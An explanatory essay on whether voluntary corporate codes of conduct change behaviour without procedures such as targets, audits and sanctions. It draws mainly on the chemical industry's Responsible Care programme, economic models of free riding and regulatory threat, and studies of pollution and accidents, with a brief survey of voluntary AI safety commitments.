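# Do non-binding corporate codes and voluntary commitments work without implementation procedures?

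## What counts as a non-binding code, and what counts as an implementation procedure?

Corporate codes of conduct are published standards for how companies should behave in areas such as pollution, working conditions, bribery and product safety. Most create no legal duty. By the end of the 1990s, most large corporations had a code, as Gordon reported in *Rules for the Global Economy* (1999). The OECD's *Private Initiatives for Corporate Responsibility* (2001) describes a disagreement about what codes achieve. Supporters regard them as a first step towards building common standards from the ground up, while critics regard them as public relations and want binding rules with sanctions instead.

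Two codes from heavy industry show how much such codes can differ. *Responsible Care*, the programme of the main US chemical trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers' Association, commits each member to "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". Each company decides how much to reduce them and by when, and sends the association a self-evaluation form once a year. The Cyanide Code covers gold and silver mines and the firms that make and transport the cyanide they use. The International Cyanide Management Institute's *Signatory and Certification Process* (2022) requires a mine already running when its owner signs up to have its first site inspection within three years. According to the institute's *The Cyanide Code*, independent auditors then return every three years and certify the operations that pass. The institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that the public can read the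 audit reports.

Both programmes are voluntary, but the mining code adds a date and an inspector. A numerical target would also add a standard for outcomes. Gordon's example of such a standard is toxic emissions below a certain level, which leaves much less room for argument than "ongoing reduction" does.

### Codes, commitments and procedures

*Multinational corporation codes of conduct* points out that there is no standard definition of a code of conduct. The OECD's *Codes of Corporate Conduct* (2001), a survey of 246 codes, included "commitments voluntarily made by companies, associations or other entities" that set standards for business activity, and excluded codes of corporate governance. Broadly, a non-binding code is any published standard of conduct that creates no legal duty by itself, whether a company, an industry, a government or an international body wrote it. Lawyers call the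 broader category soft law, which *Soft law 2.0* describes as programmes that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce.

A voluntary commitment is narrower than a code. It is a public statement by a named company that it will do something the law does not require. This excludes much of what codes contain, because a promise to obey the law adds nothing to a company's duties. Of the 145 codes in the OECD survey that deal with the environment, 68% include a promise to comply with the law and only 21% include a promise to go beyond it.

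Codes also vary in how voluntary they are. Regulators may press a company to adopt a code, and campaigners may threaten a valuable brand, while a firm unknown to the public faces little pressure from either. One such pressure is regulatory threat, the prospect that government will legislate if voluntary action fails. Companies can also use voluntary action to prevent, delay or weaken binding law, which is called pre-emption.

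An implementation procedure is any rule for carrying out a code or checking compliance with it, such as a deadline, a responsible officer, a report, an inspection, a complaint route or a penalty. Verification is a check by someone the company does not control, so the chemical industry's self-evaluation form is a procedure but not verification. A sanction is a penalty for breaking the code, such as expulsion, bad publicity, a fine or a lost contract.

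Codes contain some of these procedures much more often than others. In the OECD survey, 60% of the codes had provisions for making staff, members or business partners aware of the code, while 27% mentioned a specialised body to oversee it and 21% mentioned training. Of the environmental codes, 18% had measurable objectives, and 24% of the labour codes mentioned monitoring. Telling people about a code is inexpensive and carries little risk of embarrassment, which may explain part of the gap. However, the codes were not a random sample, and 49 of them referred to manuals, checklists and similar papers that the OECD had not seen. The survey also contains no conclusions about what companies did in practice.

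### Three scales for a rule

Lawyers and political scientists who study treaties faced the same problem earlier, because international agreements range from enforceable law to statements of hope. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) proposed three scales for classifying any rule.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses, so that others can bring legal claims and seek remedies when someone breaks it. It is highest for an unconditional treaty duty, weaker when the text contains escape clauses or verbs such as "endeavor", and lowest when the text explicitly states that it is not legally binding. Precision is the degree to which a rule specifies in advance what conduct it requires. When precision is very low, nobody can determine whether a party has complied. Delegation is the degree to which the parties authorize a third party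 to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes or make further rules. It is highest for courts with binding powers, much lower for monitoring with publicity, and lower still for confidential monitoring.

A rule can score high on one scale and low on another, as Abbott and colleagues' ratings of four well-known agreements show.

| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
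| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on ozone (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Agenda 21, the Rio environment programme (1992) | Low | High | Moderate |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |

The Vienna Convention is binding law, but most of its commitments are so general that a government could do very little and still claim to honour them. Agenda 21 is not binding, yet it sets out detailed norms, and relatively weak United Nations agencies help carry it out. A text can therefore be non-binding and still be precise and subject to outside checks. The chemical industry's pollution code is weak on all three measures: legal obligation, precision and outside checks. The Cyanide Code is equally weak in legal obligation, but outside auditors have a real role in it.

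Vague wording does the most damage where delegation is low. The Sherman Act, the US competition statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without defining the phrase, but courts have made its meaning more exact case by case. Where there is no court or agency, interpreting a rule usually falls to the actors it is meant to govern, as Abbott and colleagues observe of most international rules. A company that assesses its own progress towards "ongoing reduction" likewise decides for itself what the phrase means.

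### Eight conditions for a promise that outsiders can check

Abbott and colleagues built their scales mainly for states. Assessing a corporate code requires more criteria, because a company can rewrite its own commitments and may have competitors that have made none.

1. A checkable goal. An outsider who had the facts could tell whether the company had met it.
2. A deadline. Without one, a company that has done nothing can always claim to be on the way.
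3. A named owner, meaning a person or body who answers for the result. One oil company's code in the OECD survey makes line managers accountable for compliance in their own areas. Other codes merely make it management's job to see that employees take the code seriously.
4. Public reporting. The results have to reach people outside the company and its trade association.
5. Outside verification, by someone whom the company does not control.
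6. A consequence for breach. Twelve of the clothing-industry codes in the OECD survey allow the company to end a contract if the standard is not met. The penalty there falls on the supplier, and the company that wrote the code faces none.
7. A rule for changing the promise, which settles who may alter it, on what grounds and with how much notice. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state is its own judge of that, but it does have to make the claim.
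8. Coverage of competitors. Where only some firms bear the cost of a code, the others can free ride: they enjoy the reputation or the legal peace that it brings to the industry and pay nothing for it. When the OECD contacted nine French clothing firms with major brands in mid-1999, only one knew that codes of conduct existed. US companies had by then issued 25 of the 37 clothing-industry codes in the survey.

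Conditions 2 to 7 are implementation procedures. Whether the goal is checkable depends on the code's wording, and coverage depends on who joins.

### Four meanings of "it works"

A company that has published or signed a code has adopted it. It complies if its conduct matches the text, whatever the reason. The code has an effect if the company acts differently than it would have without the code. It reduces harm if fewer people fall ill, lose their wages or die as a result. Claims that a code "works" often rest on evidence for one of these, and the reader is left to assume the rest.

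Adopting a code, complying with it and changing conduct because of it are separate steps, and a company can easily take one without the next. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe symbolic adoption, in which a company takes on the outward form of a code but leaves its conduct unchanged, as one of the dangers of codes that carry no penalties. A company can also comply with a code that has no effect. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. They would all comply with a limit of 55 without slowing down, whereas the instruction "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, although no police officer could say exactly who had obeyed it. The example also shows that a precise rule can be easy to meet.

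A company can change its conduct without reducing the harm that prompted the code. King and Lenox point out that a chemical company could satisfy the requirement of "ongoing reduction" with a programme to use less paper in its offices. Such a programme would do nothing for the people living next to the plant.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of a legalised rule. If a rule had to be obeyed to count as strong, researchers couldn't test whether strong rules are obeyed more often. The eight conditions likewise describe only how a promise is designed, and showing that a well-designed promise changes conduct requires separate evidence.

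Effect is the hardest of the four to establish, because nobody can observe the same company in the same years both with and without the code. Comparisons between members and non-members suffer from self-selection, because companies that join already differ from those that don't. If members of a code released a fifth less waste per tonne of product than other firms, the code might have caused the gap, or the cleaner firms might have been the ones that signed. King and Lenox warn that firms with poor records may also join to hide among better ones, which could make a useful code look worthless or even harmful. A fairer test follows the same companies from before they joined and compares their progress with that of outsiders over the same period, though this can still mislead if the joiners were already changing at a different pace.

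### Who writes codes, from multinationals to AI

Of the 246 codes in the OECD survey, individual companies issued 118, trade or industry associations 92, partnerships (mainly of campaign groups and unions) 32, and intergovernmental organisations 4. Several governments have also published model codes, and some have built companies' own management systems into law enforcement. Distrust of their industries gives trade associations a particular motive to write codes. Jennifer Nash, who studied their environmental codes in the United States, found them in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

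International bodies took the lead in writing non-binding codes in the 1970s, when many governments worried about the power of multinational companies. The OECD adopted its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises in 1976, and the International Labour Organization followed with a declaration of principles in 1977. Industry associations wrote codes later, with Responsible Care in 1989 as a leading example. In the 1990s, campaigns over working conditions in clothing factories pushed retailers and brands to write codes for their suppliers.

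Researchers at Arizona State University collected 634 soft-law programmes on artificial intelligence published between 2001 and 2019, and Tech Monitor reports that around 90% of them dated from 2017 or later. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were met, according to the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*. International bodies have also issued soft law on AI. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* lists the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, updated in 2024, and UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

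The main commitments for companies that build the most capable AI models date from 2023 onwards. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House on safety, security and public trust. In October 2023, the G7 governments issued a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima Process. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed in Seoul to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump,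 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers as technical controls, an internal oversight team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

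## Why would a company keep a promise that nobody can enforce?

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment saves whatever keeping it would have cost, so many economists conclude that a code will fail unless companies that break it face sanctions. Other scholars, many of them sociologists, argue that peer pressure, new values and shared know-how can change conduct without sanctions. King and Lenox set out both positions before testing them on Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Both positions start from the fact that companies in the same industry share a reputation.

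### Why codes without sanctions may fail

Outsiders seldom know which firms in an industry pollute most, so they may hold the whole industry responsible for what its worst members do, as Lenox observes in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003). After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the shares of other chemical companies fell too. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

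Lenox treats this shared reputation as a common resource, like a fishery, and each firm has a reason to free ride on it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups need sanctions to prevent free riding. In a small group, one or two members may value the result enough to contribute more than their share. King and Lenox suggest that Du Pont was such a member because it had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation.

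A code also gives its members a kind of insurance. A company accused of environmental damage can reply that it followed accepted practice, and after an accident it can cite its membership as evidence of concern. Companies with poor records have the most use for this protection and so the most reason to join, a problem economists call adverse selection. After joining, they have less reason to spend money on safety if nobody can see whether they do. This is moral hazard, and it leads to symbolic adoption. King and Lenox note that symbolic adoption can result from naivety as well as deliberate deceit.

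Without a code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A common code makes the companies look alike, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". It protects poor performers only while outsiders cannot assess each company's conduct. Good performers lose a way to stand out. Lenox suggests that some clean firms may avoid a code because membership would damage their reputation.

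These problems would matter less if industries could punish their own members. The economist Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean, who ostracised and retaliated against members who broke their commercial code. In some New England lobster fisheries, fishermen cut the buoys from the traps of anyone who overfished. Lenox cites both cases but sees little room for modern industries to copy them. Destroying a rival's property is illegal, antitrust law prohibits collective boycotts, and regulators may object to fines agreed between competitors. A trade association can expel a member, but it needs the member's fees, and a firm that dislikes the pressure can resign.

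### How conduct might change without penalties

Managers may care about things other than formal penalties. Drawing on the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell, King and Lenox describe three kinds of force: roughly, pressure (coercive), shared values (normative) and the copying of good practice (mimetic).

The chemical association considered embarrassment its most effective form of pressure. It held thousands of meetings and forums a year, where leading firms could identify those that lagged behind and negotiate with them. A chief executive whose company compares badly in a closed meeting of other chief executives has a reason to improve, even if the public never hears of it. But this works only if somebody knows which companies are behind, and Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first only a hired consultant knew how individual members were progressing. In 1996 the association's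 board decided to give the names of lagging firms to its Responsible Care committee, and board members and staff then urged those firms to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. Shaming is a mild sanction and, like expulsion, works only on companies that want to stay in the association.

Some scholars, including Joseph Rees, who studied self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries, argue that a code can have a deeper effect by creating shared values that change what managers want. Chemical companies traditionally thought their responsibility ended at the plant fence, whereas Responsible Care extends it to the whole life of a product. A manager who sees a customer's waste disposal as the company's business will act on that view even when no inspector is present. This is the strongest claim for codes without sanctions, but also the hardest to confirm, because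 outsiders may be unable to tell a company that has changed its values from one that only says it has.

Know-how is easier to observe. Responsible Care's six codes contain more than 100 management practices, and the association ran workshops on how to apply them. Where a practice saves money as well as reducing pollution, a company needs only to hear about it to have a reason to adopt it. Nash and Howard, whose 1995 study King and Lenox cite, found that Responsible Care had most influence on firms that already had some environmental programme. Information also flowed more easily among these more advanced firms. Yet poor performers should have benefited most, since they had not yet made the easy improvements and their competitors had a reason to help them, to protect the industry's reputation.

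Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized firms whose responses to the same code varied widely. Some firms did little more than document their existing practices, and others used the programme mainly to promote a strong environmental reputation. More committed firms involved product managers, designers and marketing staff. The most committed firms put significant resources into the programme, overseen by senior management, even though they believed their practices were already strong. The interviews had no comparison group and relied on the companies' own accounts.

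Still, all 16 firms had systems for auditing the safety and handling practices of their chemical carriers, and all said they now required much more of their distributors. Nash suggests that an industry may find it easier to oversee its business partners than its own members. The partners also bear part of the cost. At members' own plants, King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme had sped up cuts in toxic releases, so informal pressure does not seem to have been enough there.

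### An illustrative example with ten firms

In a hypothetical industry, ten identical firms share a reputation. Keeping the code costs a firm 10 and raises the value of the reputation by 3 for every firm, itself included. If only one firm keeps the code, it gains 3 and pays 10, so it loses 7. If all ten keep it, each gains 30 and pays 10, for a net gain of 20.

| Number of other firms that keep the code | Result for a firm that keeps it | Result for a firm that breaks it |
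|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 9 | 20 | 27 |

All ten firms would gain if the code succeeded, but none has a reason to keep it, because each firm is 7 better off breaking it whatever the others do.

Suppose an inspector has probability *q* of catching a firm that breaks the code, and a firm that is caught pays a penalty *S*. The expected penalty is *q* × *S*, so a firm complies only if *qS* is at least 7. If the inspector catches one offender in five, the penalty must be at least 35. If the inspector catches seven in ten, a penalty of 10 is enough. Because the probability and the penalty are multiplied, an inspection that leads to no penalty does not change the firm's decision, and neither does a large fine for conduct that nobody can detect.

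An expelled firm still gets the 27 that the other nine firms' efforts bring it, so expulsion hurts it only if membership has a private value, such as access to certain customers.

Embarrassment before one's peers fits the same formula, because it is a penalty that depends on someone noticing. Know-how instead lowers the cost of compliance. If better methods reduce that cost from 10 to 3, a firm's own share of the reputational gain covers it and the code needs no enforcement. Enforcement is also unnecessary for a large company that gains 10 or more in reputation from its own compliance. Economists who insist on sanctions and sociologists who emphasise learning may therefore both be right, but about promises with different costs.

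Restraint can also be profitable for a whole industry. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King describes fishermen at Port Lincoln, Australia, who reduced their catch limits and earned more, because the lobsters left in the sea bred and made later catches easier. A single crew could presumably still gain by overfishing, so the arrangement may need some policing. Overfishing directly harms the fishermen's own livelihood, whereas pollution harms chemical companies mainly through their reputation. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by improving public perception without reducing pollution. The 3 in the example measures reputation, so it could rise without any reduction in harm.

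The threat of regulation can take the place of a penalty. Suppose a new law would cost each firm 20. The threat outweighs the 7 a firm saves by breaking the code only if breaking it raises the chance of the law by more than 35 percentage points, since 35% of 20 is 7. The firm's incentive depends on how much its own conduct changes that chance, not on how likely the law is overall. If the law is certain to pass, or certain not to, no firm can change the outcome by keeping its promise.

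This makes the threat strongest in industries with few firms. If the chance of a law rises evenly from zero, when every firm keeps the code, to certainty, when none does, each defection in an industry of ten firms adds 0.1 to that chance. The expected cost of defecting is then 2, far too little to deter it. With two firms, each defection adds 0.5 and the expected cost is 10, so both comply. With three, the expected cost is about 6.7, which falls just short. Rees judged self-regulation in the US nuclear power industry highly successful, and King and Lenox note that it involved even fewer companies than Responsible Care. The industry also had a federal regulator that could inspect and punish, so the number of firms cannot be the whole explanation.

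### Models of regulatory threat

The example treats the content of the code as fixed, but companies and governments often bargain over it. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled an agreement between a regulator and a single polluter under the threat of legislation. The company will accept a voluntary measure if it costs no more than the law's cost multiplied by the probability that the law passes. If a law costing 20 has an even chance of passing, the company would accept a measure costing up to 10.

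Segerson and Miceli found that when only one company is involved, there is always an agreement that both sides would accept. The company generally cuts more pollution when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the cuts may, but need not, reach the best level for society. A weak threat of legislation therefore still produces an agreement, but one that requires little, so a company's signature is poor evidence that it has promised much.

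When several companies are involved, free riding can prevent an agreement, but *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) showed that it doesn't always. In the paper's simplest case, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution and earn a profit of $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms don't achieve this voluntarily. Firms that take part share the required cut equally. Each cell below gives firm 1's profit, then firm 2's, after any tax.

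| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If both firms take part, each cuts 2 units and earns $96. Either could raise its profit to $100 by leaving the work to the other, so this outcome is unstable. If only one takes part, it has to cut all 4 units and earns $84, less than the free rider's $100. It stays because the tax would reduce its profit to $64 if it also withdrew. The industry therefore meets the target even though one firm does nothing. Dawson and Segerson reached a similar result for larger industries, in which some firms take part while others free ride. The industry as a whole earns more than it would under the tax, but society pays more for the same reduction because too few firms do the work.

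Every firm defects in the ten-firm example, but one complies here, and the certainty of the tax explains much of the difference. When the only participating firm withdraws, it raises the chance of the tax from zero to one, well above the 0.35 needed in the ten-firm example. For that to happen in practice, the regulator needs a numerical target, reliable emissions figures and the political power to act. The size of the target matters too. If the regulator wants total emissions of 12 units, the lone participant earns $36, the same as under the tax, so both firms staying out is also a stable outcome. Dawson and Segerson also cite a 1997 survey by the European Environment Agency, which found that small and medium-sized firms tended to free ride on agreements made through trade associations. The agency thought this might endanger the agreements even where it had little effect on the environmental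 results.

Earlier models generally assumed that a company that signs an agreement will carry it out. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, removed that assumption. In his model, a regulator can respond to a broken promise only by asking Congress for a law at a later date. The company keeps its promise only if

C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)].

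C(B) is the cost of the pollution cut the company promised, C(L) is the cost of the cut the law would require, and x(L) is what the company would spend on lobbying over the law. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the company gives to future costs today. If the law and the lobbying would together cost 20, a patient company with a δ of 0.9 would keep a promise costing up to 18, while an impatient one with a δ of 0.4 would break any promise costing more than 8.

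The impatient company would still sign. Signing costs it nothing and postpones the law, and a cost of 20 later matters to it only as much as a cost of 8 now. The regulator cannot tell in advance whether a company is impatient, because it does not know the company's discount factor. In Glachant's model, a company can therefore have a purely financial reason to adopt a commitment it does not intend to keep.

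A company that can easily weaken a bill by lobbying has less to fear from breaking its promise, but the law that would replace the promise would also achieve less. Glachant (2007) concluded in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* that such agreements can serve society better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. This is a limited defence of voluntary agreements because it depends on the alternative being a poor law. Companies may also improve their conduct before any negotiation to pre-empt a law. Whether society then benefits depends on the policy instruments available to the regulator, according to Fleckinger and Glachant (2010) in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*.

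### Repeated dealings and customers' choices

The ten firms in the example choose once, but real companies deal with the same competitors and customers for years. Suppose the firms choose every year, and all of them abandon the code for good as soon as one breaks it. The firm that breaks it gains 7 in the first year and loses 20 in every later year. Even a company that valued next year's profit at only 30% of this year's would keep the code, provided the others noticed a breach immediately.

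Abandoning the code to punish one firm would also hurt the others. If nine firms carry on without the tenth, each still earns 17, but if the code collapses, each earns nothing, so their threat to abandon it is hard to believe. Lenox suggests that large chemical companies such as Dow and Du Pont probably stayed in Responsible Care despite other firms' free riding because they gained more from it than others did. The Maghribi traders avoided this problem by punishing only the offender.

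Customers can do the same, since a buyer who goes elsewhere hurts only the company that loses the sale. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, modelled a monopolist that chooses the environmental quality of its products. Moral hazard can keep quality low when the monopolist deals with consumers only once, but it may raise quality to build a reputation if it deals with them repeatedly, depending on what they know. Brau and Carraro (2011) note in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* that joining a voluntary agreement can also increase demand for a company's products or give it access to other members' innovations. In the ten-firm example, a private benefit worth 7 would make compliance worthwhile without any penalty, but only if the company had to keep the code to receive it. If customers reward the signature alone,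 the benefit encourages companies to adopt the code but not to comply with it.

Business customers are better placed than shoppers to check whether a company keeps its promises. About a third of the members of the US textile manufacturers' association joined its optional environmental programme, and Nash found that they tended to supply brands such as Gap and Levi's, which had codes of their own. The clearest case is in chemical distribution, where Responsible Care requires manufacturers to audit their distributors. The distributors grew tired of a different audit for each supplier, so their association wrote its own code. In 1998 it made on-site inspections by an outside firm compulsory, and it expelled nine companies that refused. A manufacturer that can inspect a distributor and take its business elsewhere provides both the *q* and the *S* of the example. Nash suggests that codes may work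 best when large, well-known companies impose them on their trading partners, but she had no study comparing the environmental results.

Customers also have little reason to enforce the parts of a code that do not affect them. The distributors' inspections could satisfy a manufacturer worried about its own liability, even if people living near a warehouse learned very little from them. Each distributor owned its report, which the public usually could not read, and the association refused to name the companies it had expelled.

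## Did the chemical industry's code without sanctions change its members' conduct?

Chemical manufacturers could inspect their distributors and stop dealing with those that failed, but no customer or inspector enforced Responsible Care on the manufacturers themselves. Their conduct is therefore evidence of what a code can achieve without sanctions. Researchers can measure it using the reports of toxic releases that the US government has collected from individual plants since 1987.

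### A programme without targets

The Chemical Manufacturers' Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. King and Lenox report that between 1980 and 1990, favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. The association wanted to improve its members' environmental and safety performance and, through that, their reputation.

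Companies had to adopt the programme to belong to the association. The programme's six codes covered relations with local communities, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution and the safe use of products. They specified which functions companies had to perform and which specialists to employ, but not what results to achieve. Each company's chief executive had to sign its yearly self-evaluation, but no outsider checked it. The association told members to "move at the pace that's right for them", provided that they reported continued progress. One board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its stated policy was to remove companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none for this when King and Lenox wrote.

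Members had to make their environmental and safety policies public, and outsiders could easily check whether they did. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a US campaign organisation, telephoned 192 member facilities and asked nine questions about those policies. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, only 58% responded, and 17% of those, or about one in ten of the facilities called, answered all nine questions. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to give the information that the programme required. The association had introduced peer review two years earlier, but the reviewers did not audit companies or look for breaches of regulations. A campaign group is not a neutral examiner, and its calls covered only one duty, but they tested compliance directly, whereas the statistical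 studies look for the programme's effect on pollution and accidents.

### Toxic releases before and after 1990

King and Lenox used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of releases reported by the plants themselves. Their sample included 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

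Since some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted each release by toxicity, using the federal thresholds for reporting accidental spills. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

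When the programme began, members released more pollution than other firms of similar size in the same branch of the industry, and they tended to work in the more polluting branches. They were also larger, more dependent on chemicals and better known to the public. This fits both the theory that firms with poor records join for protection and the theory that firms with the most valuable reputations join to defend them. King and Lenox found no sign that dirtier firms rushed to join in later years or that cleaner ones left.

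King and Lenox used two statistical models to test whether members improved faster than non-members. The first compares the two groups in the same years and allows for differences in size, past pollution, branch of industry and public visibility. Members improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The gap was small but statistically significant. However, members may differ from other firms in ways the data do not record. If they reported their releases more carefully, for instance, they would look dirtier than they were.

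The second model, a fixed-effects model, compares each firm with itself, which removes any difference between firms that stays constant over time. Its estimate of the effect of membership depends on the minority of firms that joined or left during the period, because a firm that belonged throughout has no years outside the programme for comparison. Members again improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. Neither model supports the claim that the programme sped up improvement, and the evidence that it slowed it is weak.

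King and Lenox also compared the pace of change in total toxic releases before and after 1990. The yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. This difference was significant in both types of model. This result is more persuasive because it accounts for how members were performing before the code existed, although that baseline covers only three years.

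The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large reductions even if the code had contributed nothing to them. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have led non-members to improve more than members, perhaps by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside the programme. If so, comparing the two groups would miss part of the code's benefit. But they had no direct evidence of this effect, and the non-members may have had unrelated reasons to improve.

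### Correcting for who joined

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reports that toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at participants' plants between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% at other plants. Several things other than the code could have produced that gap. Participants' plants initially polluted more, so they may have had more cheap reductions still to make. Federal rules forced plants to install strict controls on hazardous air pollutants, and companies with a large share of these pollutants were more likely to join. Those companies would have cut their pollution without signing the code. The number of plants also grew from 804 in 1988 to 1,199 in 2001, so a lower average may partly reflect the arrival of cleaner plants.

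Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also questioned King and Lenox's fixed-effects model. Few plants changed their membership status, and King and Lenox had estimated some plants' size from a production figure that companies report inconsistently. For example, a plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80, and such errors can hide a real effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for an instrumental variable, something that makes a company more likely to join Responsible Care but does not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Their example is Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper because the company has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing has changed there. Comparing plants that became members for such reasons with similar plants outside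 the programme comes closer to isolating the effect of membership.

This information comes from a company's other plants, so it isn't available for companies with only one. For the full sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger instead used whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, when members joined for benefits such as lobbying and public relations. They also used how common participation was in the plant's branch of the industry.

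The Dow example assumes that what the company learns in New Jersey does not help it reduce pollution in Louisiana. If it did help, the Louisiana plant would become cleaner for reasons unrelated to the code, and the analysis would wrongly attribute the improvement to the code.

The published version of the study, from 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of that decline. Pollution intensity, which accounts for plant size, was 15.1% higher at members' plants.

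An increase is surprising, since nothing in the code encouraged companies to pollute more. Membership may have relieved some of the outside pressure on companies, as the theory of moral hazard predicts. The size of the increase is uncertain. An earlier draft by the same economists, which covered 2,735 plants, found no statistically significant average difference between participating plants and others. The finding that the programme did not reduce pollution is firmer, because it appears in both versions and in King and Lenox's work.

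Some companies might still have cut pollution while others free-rode, as in Dawson and Segerson's model, without this showing up in the average. In their draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for such a group and found that the programme had significantly reduced pollution intensity at only about 1% of participating plants. Dirtier plants responded somewhat better than cleaner ones, perhaps because they came under more pressure from other members or had more to learn from them.

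### The evidence on accidents

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US national commission recommended that the oil and gas drilling industry regulate itself along the lines of Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran write in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that nobody had tested at that point whether the programme prevented accidents. They examined 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001, and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three or more in hospital.

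Members had 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members. This comparison may be unfair to the programme, because members also tended to run more hazardous plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran again used an instrumental variable, this time the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The law required companies with a high share to reduce those pollutants, so Responsible Care's pollution code cost them little extra and they could join for the good publicity. The required equipment burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant. It does not prevent falls or pressure building up in a reactor, so it should have little direct effect on accidents.

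That reasoning would fail if companies that emit more of these pollutants also ran more dangerous plants for other reasons. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran tried to guard against this by controlling for each plant's size, pollution intensity, union status and history of safety inspections.

They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%. The table shows their modelled accident rates for these plants with and without the programme.

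| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Accidents prevented per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31% | 1.32% | 2.99 |
| Process accidents and those involving breaches related to the codes | 6.70% | 0.95% | 5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10% | 0.50% | 0.60 (not statistically significant) |

The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so they cannot be more common. Yet the model's estimates without the programme are 6.70% for the subset and 4.31% for all accidents, which suggests that the estimates are very rough. The first two reductions are also significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use.

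A second method, which matches member plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. At the observed accident rate, this would mean the programme prevented about three accidents in ten rather than seven. Even this smaller effect would have avoided losses of about $180 million a year. By contrast, no one has shown that the programme's pollution code reduced harm.

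The benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010, they found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme may have helped only its early members, or that other companies caught up. Alternatively, the original estimate may have been too high.

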